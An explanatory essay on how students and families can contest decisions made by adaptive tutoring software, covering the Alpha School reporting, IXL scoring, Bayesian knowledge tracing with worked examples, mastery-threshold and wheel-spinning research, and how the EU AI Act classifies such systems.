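# Contesting AI-supported decisions in education, and human oversight of adaptive tutoring

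## What adaptive tutoring decides, and what it means to contest a decision

An adaptive tutoring system is software that chooses a student's content, pace or help based on that student's earlier responses. Examples include a maths program that gives a harder question after several right answers, and a chatbot tutor, built on a language model, that gives a fuller explanation after a mistake. Most of these systems keep a learner model, a stored estimate of what the student knows, and use it to choose the next step.

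Teachers have always made these choices too, and a student who disagreed could say so. When software makes them, the student may not know there was a choice, and the adult in the room may not know how to change it. Contesting a decision means challenging it by any route, whether in the software, with a teacher or through a formal procedure. How formal the route should be depends a good deal on the decision.

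### Alpha School in Brownsville

Alpha School, a chain of American private schools, lets software make more of these choices than most schools do. According to Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*, its students work with an AI tutor for two hours each morning, or longer if they miss their benchmarks. Adults called guides supervise and motivate the students but don't plan lessons.

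The campus in Brownsville, Texas, opened in 2022. In the 2023–24 school year, about half a dozen families there complained about the teaching model and anxiety caused by AI-set learning targets, according to documents seen by Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson for their CNN report *What if I told you this school had no teachers?* At a town hall in 2023, parents described children who stayed up late or logged extra hours on the apps to raise their numbers. One mother, Jessica Lopez, withdrew her two daughters in 2024. Both girls had met their targets on paper, but Lopez says that when they moved to public school, she found they had fallen behind.

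Alpha denies any link between its schools and anxiety. It told CNN that Brownsville in those years ran a part-homeschool model, which the company calls "confusing and ineffective", and that the school today does not resemble it. When The Texas Tribune (2026) asked about the reporting by CNN and by the magazine Wired, a spokesperson called it inaccurate and potentially defamatory. She said Wired had received documents that contradicted its main claims, but she did not share them with the Tribune because some of the strongest evidence involved children's mental health records. Other parents are happy with the school. Jennifer Gabler, whose three children are still at Brownsville, told CNN that her youngest made rapid progress in reading within four or five weeks, and that later changes to the apps had reduced stress.

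As evidence about the software this is thin: a few families, one campus, an early version of the model. Alpha's critics also say it won't let independent researchers in, while Alpha says it has hired its own. The more useful part of the story is what the parents could do about a target they thought was wrong. They spoke up at a town hall, Lopez wrote to the co-founder, and several families left. A child stuck on a target needs something in between. The obvious candidate is a teacher who looks at the work and changes the target, but Gabler, who likes the school, told CNN that it has a strict policy of "zero teaching" by its staff. (Alpha says children do have access to credentialed specialists, for instance in reading.)

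Later reporting makes the targets themselves look questionable. Alpha promises that students will learn twice as fast as their peers. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) cites internal data, first reported by The New York Times, in which only 42% of students met that goal in both maths and reading. Among students who started at or below the national median in maths, 37% met the maths goal by winter. A growth goal for the year is different from a child's daily benchmark, but if most children miss the yearly goal, a child who keeps missing the daily benchmark is not obviously at fault.

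A student may get a question wrong because the lesson was bad, but in the learner model that student looks the same as one who didn't understand. 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* cites internal company documents, according to which Alpha's AI-generated lessons sometimes do "more harm than good". Alpha's spokesperson told Scientific American that the team spends its days "poking holes in everything" to improve it.

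This tutoring now reaches public school students, whose families can't leave so easily. Texas's State Board of Education rejected Alpha's bid for a publicly funded charter school by 10 votes to 3 in 2025, over concerns that included AI teaching and screen time. Churchill (2026) found in *Texas’ Education Board Raised Questions About an AI Learning Tool* that within three months of the vote, the state's education commissioner was in talks about using the same platform in public schools. According to Arshad, more than 2,600 public school students in Texas and South Carolina now use it. Houston's superintendent said students in the pilot there spent more time on the apps than planned, which cut into other activities.

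### The decisions, from small to large

Adaptive tutoring software makes very different kinds of decisions, which the table lists from smallest to largest. The durations are approximate because they depend on how a school sets up the software.

| Decision | Whom it affects | How long the effect lasts | How easily someone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next exercise | The student | Minutes | Very easily; another exercise replaces it |
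| Hint: whether help appears, and how much | The student | Minutes, or longer if help never comes | Easily; a teacher can step in and help |
| Pace: how much work, how fast | The student, and the family if work spills into the evening | Days to weeks | Easily from now on, but lost time stays lost |
| Permission to move on | The student | Days to months, since later topics build on this one | Easily, if a teacher notices and the software allows it |
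| Alert to the teacher | The flagged student, and any student the alert missed | Weeks, and the teacher's impression may outlast it | A false alarm, easily; a missing alert, only by chance |
| Report that feeds a grade | The student, parents, later teachers | A term or more | With difficulty once the grade is out |
| Course placement | The student and the family | A year or more | Hard; the student has missed the other course's content |

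IXL, a commercial practice program, illustrates the lower-level decisions. (An education researcher who saw Alpha's maths software told Scientific American that it resembled IXL.) IXL gives each student a SmartScore from 0 to 100 on every skill. IXL's *SmartScore Goal Poster* explains that the score isn't a percentage and that questions get harder or easier as it changes. This adjustment is the "next exercise" decision, and if it goes wrong the student gets one unsuitable question.

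Permission to move on is a bigger matter. IXL's guide for teachers and parents treats a score of 80 as proficiency and says it "could be the perfect stopping point". Past 90, the rules get much stricter: IXL adds 1 or 2 points for a right answer and takes off 3 to 8 for a wrong one. Suppose the typical gain is 1.5 and the typical loss 5.5, the midpoints of those ranges. A student who gets four questions in five right then gains 1.2 points per question on average and loses 1.1. She is answering 80% of hard questions correctly and going almost nowhere. At the harshest values, 1 and 8, she would need to get eight in nine right just to stand still. (Many other systems use a mastery threshold instead: the estimated probability of knowing a skill at which the student may move on, often 0.95.)

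Her teacher may well have put her there. IXL lets teachers choose 80, 90 or 100 as the goal, for one student or for a group, and IXL's *Set SmartScore goals for your suggested skills* advises that 80 suits many students, while 90 and 100 may be better for extra credit or review. The goal then applies to every skill the teacher suggests to that student in the subject, so one setting can leave a student saying "the computer won't let me move on" for months. The provider (the company that supplies the system) wrote the scoring rule, but the deployer (the school that uses it) picked the goal, so a parent who complains only to the company will have gone to the wrong place.

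Software usually informs higher-level decisions rather than making them, but that isn't always safer. *A Hint is Not a Diploma*, a Getting Smart essay on AI in school decisions, puts dropout dashboards and placement recommendations in a middle tier of risk because they can quietly shape what teachers expect of a student. In theory, missing alerts worry me less than the table's last column would suggest, since a teacher who knows the class will catch some of what the software misses.

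A practice score is formative when it guides what a student does next, and summative when it counts towards a grade, a qualification or progression to the next stage. The same score can become summative without any change to the software if a teacher copies it into the gradebook. Whether the law treats the system as high-risk depends partly on how its scores are used.

### Asking why, challenging, overriding, appealing

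When the software keeps a student on adding fractions for a third week, four different things can happen. Schools that don't distinguish between them tend to offer the first and call it the fourth.

A student can ask why the tutoring software made a decision about her. If the software or the teacher tells her that she got three of her last ten questions wrong, she knows more, but the decision hasn't changed.

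A student can challenge a tutoring program's decision by pointing out, for example, that she typed 0.5 where the program required 1/2, and asking that the three answers marked wrong for this reason not count. Some systems have an open learner model, which the student can see and, in some designs, dispute or change. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) argues that students should be able to see and modify the model.

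A student's teacher can override the system by replacing its choice with another. For example, he might look at her written work, decide she can add fractions well, and move her on to multiplying them. He can do this without her asking, and if she does ask, he doesn't have to agree with her reasons.

Finally, she or her parents can appeal. Suppose the school used the software's end-of-term report to put her in the lower maths group. Her parents write to the head of department, who has the authority to review the placement and correct it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for an impartial review within a set time, ending in an explanation and a remedy. For private organisations, it suggests an internal appeal unit independent of whoever made the decision. In a small school, that unit may just be someone other than the teacher who set the goal.

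Challenging and appealing a decision are both ways to contest it. Asking why it was made isn't, although it is hard to contest a decision without an answer. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) draws this distinction by defining contesting as altering a past decision. That definition fits the placement well but fits smaller decisions, such as the choice of an exercise, badly. Students don't want to change which fractions question they got last Tuesday. They want a corrected estimate of what they know, so that tomorrow's questions are different. For small decisions, the thing to contest is therefore usually the learner model or the threshold, and seldom a single exercise.

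The same paper argues that contesting a decision gets harder when the machine only recommends and a human has the final say, because the student also needs to know what the human made of the recommendation. It adds that the information she needs may have nothing to do with the model's inner workings, since the error can lie elsewhere. A faulty lesson is one such error. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* describes another, in which a system trained only on data from high achievers is used in a low-achieving class.

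Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, watch, correct and stop a system. Getting Smart quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, as saying that oversight is meaningful only if the human involvement improves the decisions and isn't a formality.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the machine doesn't flag. Research in settings such as aviation has found that people do both, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

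### Whether small decisions need formal rights

A Getting Smart essay argues that scrutiny of a decision should depend on what happens to the learner if it is wrong. It considers basic monitoring enough for practice items and hints, because the help is advisory, a teacher can easily override it, and a mistake has very little effect on the learner. It reserves closer scrutiny for decisions that act as gates, such as grade promotion, graduation and special education, for which it demands strong evidence of validity and a real appeal to a person. The EDPS (2026) similarly accepts, in a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions generally, that lower-risk uses may justify lighter oversight, provided that someone still defines and documents it.

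If a student works for two hours a day and each exercise takes two minutes, the software makes 60 choices a day and 10,800 in a 180-day school year. Reviewing every choice at ten minutes each would take 1,800 hours for one student.

The other view is that the same 10,800 choices should be judged by their combined effect. A child may not reach algebra this year because the software never serves it, even though nobody decided that. No single decision is then large enough to appeal, although the result may be as serious as a placement. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) recommends that designers specify which decisions run fully automatically and which a human reviews. It also recommends that they study how authority shifts between learners, instructors and systems over time, and make those shifts visible and open to challenge. The Brownsville complaints fit this view, since parents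 objected to months of targets and hours rather than to a single exercise.

The two views are fairly close. Hardly anyone wants an appeal form for a hint, and the second view is satisfied if a family can get the accumulated pattern reviewed, including the threshold, the pace and the three weeks on fractions. They disagree mainly about whether these decisions are "reversible". Getting Smart's lowest tier is low-risk because someone can easily override the software, but that depends on the school as much as on the software. A teacher has to look at the work, know how to change the setting and be willing to do it. The software may not be easy to override where the adults in the room don't teach.

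So the dispute depends on facts that can be checked, namely whether a wrong estimate is corrected after a few more questions or persists for weeks, whether teachers notice when it persists, and whether the student is better off when they step in. If most errors are short-lived and teachers catch the rest, informal arrangements are enough for decisions that don't affect recorded grades.

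## How an adaptive system decides, and where it goes wrong

How the software calculates its estimates affects whether a wrong one corrects itself after a few questions or lasts for weeks. The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the early 1990s for a program that taught students to write code. According to *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, the program was built on several hundred programming rules. For each rule, it stored the probability that the student had learned it, and it updated that probability every time the student had a chance to use the rule. Corbett and Anderson (1994) gave the method its standard form in *Knowledge tracing*, and it is still the most widely used at scale, according to the teaching slides *KT Learning Lab 1*.

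### Four numbers and a threshold

Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. Nobody can observe this directly, so the software stores a probability and moves it up or down with each answer. Four numbers, set in advance for each skill, determine how far it moves:

- **Initial knowledge** is the probability that the student knows the skill before the first question (0.3 in the example below).
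- **Learning** is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill picks it up while working on one question (0.1).
- **Slip** is the probability that a student who knows the skill gets a question wrong anyway (0.1).
- **Guess** is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill gets it right (0.2).

These values are realistic. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (Xia, Schmucker and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, taken from a working equation tutor that has the same four numbers for every skill.

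Call the current estimate p. A right answer has two possible explanations: the student knew the skill and didn't slip, or didn't know it and guessed. The new estimate is the weight of "knew it" divided by the weight of both explanations together:

p × (1 − slip) / (p × (1 − slip) + (1 − p) × guess)

After a wrong answer, the student either knew the skill and slipped, or didn't know it and failed to guess:

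p × slip / (p × slip + (1 − p) × (1 − guess))

In both cases the software then allows for the possibility that the student has just learned the skill. It multiplies the remaining probability (one minus the estimate) by the learning rate and adds the result to the estimate. After a first right answer, the estimate is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66, and the allowance for learning raises it to 0.69.

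| Question | Answer | Estimate before | After the answer | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2 | Right | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 3 | Right | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 (moves on) |
| *3, if wrong instead* | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| *4* | Right | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| *5* | Right | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 (moves on) |

With a mastery threshold of 0.95, three right answers in a row are enough for the system to treat a skill as mastered. If the third answer is a slip, such as a typing error, the student has to answer two more questions correctly. That is a mild penalty, and the system corrects itself quickly for most students.

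### When the numbers don't fit the student

Suppose the student who is stuck on adding fractions is called Rosa. She can add fractions, but three in ten of her answers are marked wrong because she types 0.5 for 1/2. Other students would have a similar error rate for other reasons, such as a motor disability that makes the keyboard hard to use, or word problems written in their second language.

The software assumes a slip rate of 0.1. A student who knows the skill and slips one time in ten gets the first three questions right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. Rosa slips three times in ten, so her probability is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.34. About two times in three, she does not go straight through, even though she already knows the material.

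On average she needs about six questions to reach the threshold, while the student with the lower slip rate needs just under four. About one time in ten, she still hasn't reached it after ten questions. The extra questions are an irritation on one skill, but over a hundred skills they add up to more than two hundred. Her three weeks on fractions must have another cause. If the program rejected seven of her answers in ten, because most of the exercises had answers she writes as decimals, she would need about fifty questions on average. A much stricter rule for moving on would also explain the delay. She may also be unable to add fractions after all, and a teacher ought to check that first.

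Giving the software her true slip rate doesn't help much. With slip set to 0.3, a wrong third answer lowers the estimate to 0.75 instead of 0.63, but she still needs three right answers in a row at the start, or two more after that wrong answer. Most of the harm comes from the wrong answers themselves, so letting her type 0.5 would help her more than any adjustment to the model.

### How high to set the threshold

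The threshold of 0.95 is a convention. With a higher threshold, fewer students move on without knowing the skill, but more practise what they already know.

The best evidence on what the extra practice achieves comes from a randomized experiment, reported in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* (Journal of Educational Data Mining, 2025). The paper is by Matayoshi, Cosyn and two colleagues, who all work for ALEKS, a maths and science program owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, with more than 7 million users. ALEKS uses points instead of probabilities. A right answer earns 1 point, or 2 if the previous answer was also right, and a wrong answer usually loses 1. The high threshold is 5 points, which students can reach with three right answers in a row, and the low threshold is 3 points, which they can reach with two. Normally a test at the start of the course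 determines which threshold a topic gets. From April 2023 to November 2024, ALEKS picked the threshold at random for one topic in ten.

That produced almost 33 million attempts at a topic. Students mastered 78.9% of topics under the high threshold and spent an average of 6.6 minutes, compared with 80.9% and 5.1 minutes under the low one. ALEKS's later tests also included randomly chosen topics that students had already mastered, to check what they remembered. At first, students who had met the high threshold did nearly 3 percentage points better. After several weeks, when students were getting about 60% of these questions right, the gap was under 2 points. So the high threshold took almost 30% more time and led to a small gain in retention that shrank within weeks.

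The gain was bigger for students who began a topic with a wrong answer, peaking at more than 4 points before it also shrank. It was also bigger for harder topics. Matayoshi and colleagues suggest using the high threshold less often and targeting the topics where it helps most.

The experiment compared three in a row with two in a row, so it provides little evidence about looser rules. And since nine topics in ten kept their usual threshold, it doesn't show what happens to a student who meets only the low threshold on every topic, with each topic building on the last. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) found that students with higher mastery estimates did better in the next lesson. But stronger students would do better there anyway, so the randomized result deserves more weight.

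For Rosa, the low threshold would raise her chance of going straight through from 0.34 to 0.49.

An adaptive system may move slow learners on too soon. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) simulated two groups of students. The slow learners had a 5% chance of learning the skill on each question, and the fast learners had a 30% chance. They then fitted a single model to both groups, as a company would with a mixed population, and got a learning rate of about 10%, which overestimates how fast the slow learners learn. When students moved on once the model put their probability of knowing the skill at 95%, 5.5% of slow learners moved on without knowing it, compared with 0.3% of fast learners. Under a simpler rule of three right answers in a row, the figures were 10.3% and 0.9%. Requiring five in a row cut them to 0.4% and 0.02%, but the average student who had learned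 the skill then did about ten unnecessary questions instead of four or five.

These students were simulated and 5% is not a large number, but Corbett and Anderson reported the same pattern in real students in 1994, in a passage that Doroudi and Brunskill quote. Students who made many errors got more practice than their classmates but still less than they needed. When Corbett and Anderson adjusted the model's numbers for each student, it predicted test scores better. Yet weaker students still tended to score lower on the final test, even though the model estimated that nearly all students had mastered the material. The gaps could also grow, since each topic builds on the ones before it.

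Rosa and a slow learner can have similar logs, with a few right answers, a few wrong ones and a middling estimate. Raising the threshold for everyone protects the slow learner but holds Rosa back. No single setting is right for both, which is one reason to let students bring evidence that isn't in the log.

The estimate itself can also mislead, because its meaning depends on the model. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) tests six models on four sets of real student records. Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates how likely it is that a student knows a skill, while newer models built on neural networks estimate how likely she is to get the next question right. On data from ASSISTments, an American maths platform, a threshold of 0.80 let students move on in 88.9% of cases under Bayesian knowledge tracing and in 11.3% under a neural model.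 The pattern reversed in a university database course, where all of the neural models let everyone through and Bayesian knowledge tracing let through two thirds.

The difference matters for Rosa, who gets 70% of questions right. A model that accurately estimated her chance of getting the next question right would settle at about 0.70. At a threshold of 0.80 she might never move on, and the more accurate the model, the more likely that would be. A school that keeps the same threshold when it changes provider may therefore be applying a completely different rule.

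Meng and colleagues also found that stricter thresholds didn't reliably narrow the gap between stronger and weaker students after they moved on. In the most extreme case, students with the strongest records moved on 3.26 times as often as those with the weakest. Thresholds are meant to produce some of that difference, and the study used existing logs without assigning students to thresholds, so it can't show that a strict threshold harmed anyone. The researchers didn't examine disability, language or ethnicity.

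### Too much practice, and practice without end

Over-practice means continuing to practise a skill after mastering it. It happens even when the estimates are right, because most exercises involve several skills. The software may choose a problem for the one skill a student lacks, and she then has to work through all the steps she has already mastered (*Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*, 2026).

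Xia and colleagues measured over-practice in the records of 164 pupils in grades 6 to 8 who used Lynnette, a tutor for solving equations. On each of the five most-practised skills, pupils did an average of 6 to 10 steps after reaching mastery, out of 15 to 18 in total. The researchers then simulated a remedy in which the software ends a problem early once the pupil has mastered every remaining step. This cut over-practice by up to 35.7% and left under-practice almost unchanged. The reduction depended heavily on how the tutor picked problems, and with some methods it was close to zero. They did not test the remedy on real pupils, and they point out that removing the easy steps leaves work that is harder and possibly more discouraging. Still, a pupil could reasonably complain about 6 to 10 needless steps per skill, even if the software made no error about her.

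The opposite problem, in which students practise a skill over and over without reaching the threshold, is worse. *Wheel-Spinning* (Beck and Gong, 2013) names it after a car stuck in snow or mud. Knowledge tracing allows it to go on for ever. With the numbers in Rosa's example, the estimate for a student who gets every question wrong settles at about 0.11, because after each question the software allows for a one-in-ten chance that she has just learned the skill. The formula is based on the assumption that practice works, so it cannot detect from any run of wrong answers that this practice isn't working.

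Gong (2014), in *Student Modeling in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, measured how often students wheel-spin in two American tutors, using data from 2005–06 and 2010–11. She counted a student as having mastered a skill after three right answers in a row, and as wheel-spinning if that hadn't happened within 15 problems in the Cognitive Algebra Tutor or 10 in ASSISTments. Between 8% and 35% of student-skill pairs in the algebra tutor were wheel-spinning, and between 8% and 45% in ASSISTments. The ranges are wide because many students stopped early, and nobody knows whether they would have mastered the skill. In the algebra tutor, the wheel-spinning pairs took up at least 27% of all practice time. On average, these students did 26 problems on the skill and got 8 right, while students who mastered a skill needed 5 problems.

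Gong also put the chance that an ASSISTments student without mastery after ten problems would ever reach it at 0.089, which she called "rather grim odds". Judging by her own counts, this seems too low, because it treats everyone who stopped before the tenth problem as a failure. About 45% of all pairs were without mastery at the tenth problem, but 38% had already stopped, so only about 7% were still practising. Students went on to master the skill by the thirtieth problem in 4% of all pairs, or roughly half of those still practising. Some of them will have been lucky, since a student who gets one question in three right has about a 39% chance of getting three in a row somewhere in the next twenty.

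Ten problems without success doesn't show that a student can't learn the skill, but it is a good time for a person to check on the student, which is easy to arrange. ALEKS has a similar rule and suggests another topic after five wrong answers in a row.

*Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors* (Rodrigo and Beck, 2014) linked wheel-spinning to confusion, and found no causal link to boredom, among students in the Philippines who used a tutor on scatterplots. Students who were wheel-spinning tended to game the system, for instance by clicking through the hints to get the answer, but the analysis suggested that being stuck led to the gaming. This is one fairly small study, and it drew its causal conclusions from observation without an experiment. Still, a teacher who sees a child clicking through hints should at least consider that the child was stuck first, rather than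 assume the child isn't trying.

### Other ways of choosing

Many systems use other methods instead of knowledge tracing or alongside it, and what a student could sensibly challenge depends on the method.

Item response theory, which comes from testing, places students and questions on the same scale and calculates the probability of a right answer from the distance between them. In the simplest version, a student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and a student one unit above it has a 73% chance. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* contrasts knowledge tracing, which follows a student's learning over time, with item response theory, which captures how a problem's difficulty interacts with the student's ability. An adaptive test uses item response theory to pick the next question that will reveal the most about the student.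 The obvious thing to contest is a mislabelled difficulty, because a question that is harder than its label makes everyone who misses it look weaker than they are.

ALEKS uses a prerequisite map, which records which topics a student must learn before others. Its opening test estimates the probability that the student can already do each topic in the course, and uses the map to sort the topics and identify those she is ready to learn. One wrong result on an early topic can therefore block every topic that depends on it. The map may also be wrong if it makes one topic a prerequisite for another that doesn't need it.

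Recommenders suggest exercises, courses or whole learning paths. According to Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, recommenders base these suggestions on a learner's preferences, ability and needs. Using preferences can be a problem because a student who keeps choosing easy exercises may get more of them, without anyone having decided that she should stay at that level.

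A chatbot tutor may have no stored estimate of what the student knows and no threshold. Its choices come from a prompt (instructions written by the provider) and from the conversation so far. If Rosa asks such a tutor why she is still on fractions, she will get a fluent answer, but there will be no number to look up or correct.

In *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025), Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues compared a widely used language model with a neural knowledge-tracing model at predicting whether a student would get the next question right. The knowledge-tracing model did better, even after the researchers trained the language model for the task. The language model made larger errors early on, when little was known about the student, and sometimes moved its estimate of a skill in the wrong direction. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*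 (2025), Borchers and Shou took 75 real tutoring situations and removed one piece of information at a time, such as the hint or the student's mistakes, to see whether the models' replies changed. Only removing the student's mistakes made a clear difference.

The models in that second study were Llama 3 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and today's models may well do much better on both tests. There is also more recent evidence that chatbot tutors can teach. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared several versions of a language-model tutor that all gave students practice and then feedback, and students made substantial gains with every version. This supports the use of practice and feedback, but doesn't show how well a chatbot judges when a student is ready to move on. Hooshyar and colleagues recommend adding a learner model to the chatbot, and a school that wants its students to be able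 to contest decisions should ask whether its provider has done so.

### Errors that a student could contest

Rosa's case could involve any of five errors. They have different remedies, and often different people have to apply them.

| What is wrong | Example | What would show it | Who can usually fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Her brother did a session on her account | Dates and times in the log | The school or the provider |
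| Marking | The program rejects 0.5 for 1/2 | The answer she typed | The provider |
| Skill label | A word problem that tests reading counts as "adding fractions" | She gets the bare sums right and the word problems wrong | The provider |
| Parameters | The slip rate is 0.1 and hers is 0.3 | The same questions done on paper or aloud | The provider |
| Goal | The threshold is higher than the next topic requires | What the next topic actually uses | The teacher or the school |

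Errors in the data are easy to understand but sometimes very hard to notice. Yu and colleagues list careless answers, guessing, missed attempts and sudden changes in behaviour as ordinary features of real school data. Researchers have built filters for these, but the filters rely on assumptions about what noise looks like and lack information that a student has about her own data, such as that she was ill for a week.

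A tutor can also reject a correct method. Lynnette, the equation tutor, does not let a pupil begin 3x − 2 = 4 by dividing by 3, because it accepts only whole numbers. The step is valid algebra, but it is recorded as an error. Asking for help has a similar effect. Xia and colleagues treated any step on which a pupil used a hint as an incorrect attempt. *KT Learning Lab 1* confirms that this is standard practice and that only the first attempt at a question counts. A cautious student who checks a hint before answering can therefore look weaker than one who guesses. She could fairly ask the school to tell her this in advance.

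Skill labels are unreliable when the list of skills is too coarse, or when one exercise involves several skills. Gong followed the usual research convention of counting a multi-skill exercise once for each skill, so a student's mistake in multiplying also counts against their record in adding fractions. Xia and colleagues warn that a coarse list can hide a difficult skill inside an easy one. The software may then withhold practice the student needs.

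Parameters are the hardest for a student to contest, since she can't see them and wouldn't know what they ought to be. They are also less reliable than they look. Gong fitted the four numbers for 106 maths skills from the records of 199 students, and for 29 of the skills the result implied that a typical student would need more than 50 problems to reach 0.95. A better statistical method cut that to 17 skills, but on a second set of data it raised the count from 22 to 28. One cause is that the software lets fast learners leave as soon as they reach the threshold, so they contribute few answers, while students who are stuck contribute many. According to *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (2026), this can distort estimates of how fast students learn. A student can contest the software's estimate of her skill without arguing about parameters, by doing five fraction sums on paper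 in front of her teacher. If she gets them right, the estimate is wrong, whatever the cause.

A poorly chosen goal is the error that a school can most easily correct, because the school usually chose the goal. It is also the least clearly an error. Meng and colleagues calculated the best threshold under 30 sets of priorities that varied the weight given to saving practice time and to letting more students move on. The average best threshold ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 for the neural models and from 0.50 to 0.89 for Bayesian knowledge tracing. The data do not determine which priorities are right. A threshold of 0.95 is therefore a judgement that someone made, perhaps by leaving a default alone, and the school should be able to explain it to a parent who asks. Lowering the threshold is a different remedy from having a teacher move Rosa on by hand, which carries its own risks.

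## Which decisions carry a legal right to an explanation or a review

The law rarely requires a school to explain its mastery threshold to a parent who asks. Legal rights to an explanation or a review mostly depend on how much a decision affects the person, and in some laws also on whether a human had a real part in it. The software's choice of Rosa's next fractions question affects her too little to give rise to these rights. Putting her in the lower maths group probably affects her enough in Europe, but this is much less clear in the United States.

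For small decisions, families have to rely on data protection law, which lets people see and correct stored information about themselves whether or not it has serious consequences.

### What the EU AI Act lists

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts most of its duties on high-risk systems. Annex III to the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and point 3 covers education. In the amended wording, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, it has four parts:

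- (a) deciding access or admission to education, or assigning people to institutions
- (b) evaluating learning outcomes, including when those outcomes serve to "steer the learning process"
- (c) assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- (d) monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task or prepares material for a human's assessment. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling as processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to analyse or predict their performance. A learner model does this almost by definition, so an adaptive tutoring system that keeps one is high-risk if it is on the list.

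### Where the Commission draws the line

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, propose that part (b) of the list should cover only summative evaluation. Paragraphs 222 to 224 leave out systems that adjust difficulty to a student's performance, AI tutors that give personalised feedback, and dashboards that track progress for teachers. The Commission reasons that such systems generally support learning and don't make final decisions about anyone's education.

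If that reading holds, the next exercise, the hint, the pace and the alert to the teacher all fall outside the high-risk rules. So do Rosa's three weeks on fractions, probably. (One sort of alert is illegal outright. The Act bans emotion recognition in education institutions, as the European Commission's *AI Act* overview notes, so a tutor can't watch children through a webcam and report who looks bored. Medical and safety uses are exempt.)

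Two of the Commission's examples could run on the same learner model, but only one is high-risk. The first is a learning assistant that gives students feedback and produces a report at the end of each unit, with grades, strengths and weaknesses. It is high-risk because the teacher also uses the reports to decide grades at the end of the period. The second is a learning companion for students with autism, dyslexia or ADHD, which adjusts materials, pace and format and informs the teacher's instruction. It isn't high-risk, because it isn't intended for grading.

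Placement tools, by contrast, are high-risk. The Commission puts an adaptive test that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class under part (c), even though teachers can reject the recommendation. Part (a) also covers assigning students to particular courses within a school. The Commission says human involvement has no effect on whether a use is on the high-risk list, so adding a teacher's sign-off doesn't take a tool off it. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow for human oversight anyway.

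The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intended, which causes problems when a school uses it for something else. Suppose a provider sells a program only for practice, and a maths department starts copying its scores into the gradebook. The provider has done nothing wrong, but under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including the technical documentation. Few schools could manage that. A written rule that keeps practice scores out of the gradebook is much easier to adopt.

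### "Steer the learning process"

The Act's wording seems to fit adaptive tutoring better than the Commission's reading of it does. A learner model evaluates what Rosa has learned, and the software uses the result to choose what she does next, which plainly steers her learning process. The Commission partly concedes this in paragraph 221, where it mentions adaptive resources and progression to more advanced content as possible uses of an evaluation. Two paragraphs later, it limits part (b) to summative assessment. Under that reading, the phrase about steering adds very little, because a final grade is an evaluation of learning outcomes whether or not it steers anything.

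The Commission has arguments for its narrower reading. "Learning outcomes" in education policy usually means what a learner has achieved against a set standard, often at the end of a unit. According to the Act's preamble, the education systems are listed because they can affect the course of a person's life, and a fractions question can't do that. The wide reading would also put every adaptive spelling app that a school assigns under the same rules as software that grades final exams, because systems that profile people can't use the exemption in Article 6(3).

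The practical argument is the strongest of these, but it is about what the law ought to cover. It also assumes that each tutoring decision can be considered separately, when a year of them can determine whether a student reaches algebra, as the first section explained. The Commission's test depends on a "final decision", and this process never produces one.

Systems that decide when a student may move on are the hardest to classify. In paragraph 227 the Commission describes systems that use a student's current knowledge to determine the most suitable course, programme or training module to follow next, and it treats them as high-risk under part (c). A mastery threshold does something very similar, one topic at a time. The size of the step most likely reconciles this with paragraph 224, since moving from adding fractions to multiplying them happens within a course, unlike moving up to a higher-level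 course. But the Commission hasn't said how big a module has to be, so a system that holds a student back from a whole unit could be classified either way.

None of this is settled, because the guidelines are neither binding nor final. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines, and in early December its publication page still offers only the draft. Its help desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, describes a consultation open until 23 July, with formal adoption to follow. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, expects a final version by the end of the year. A school signing a contract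 now should get the provider's classification in writing, along with what the provider will do if the final text changes it.

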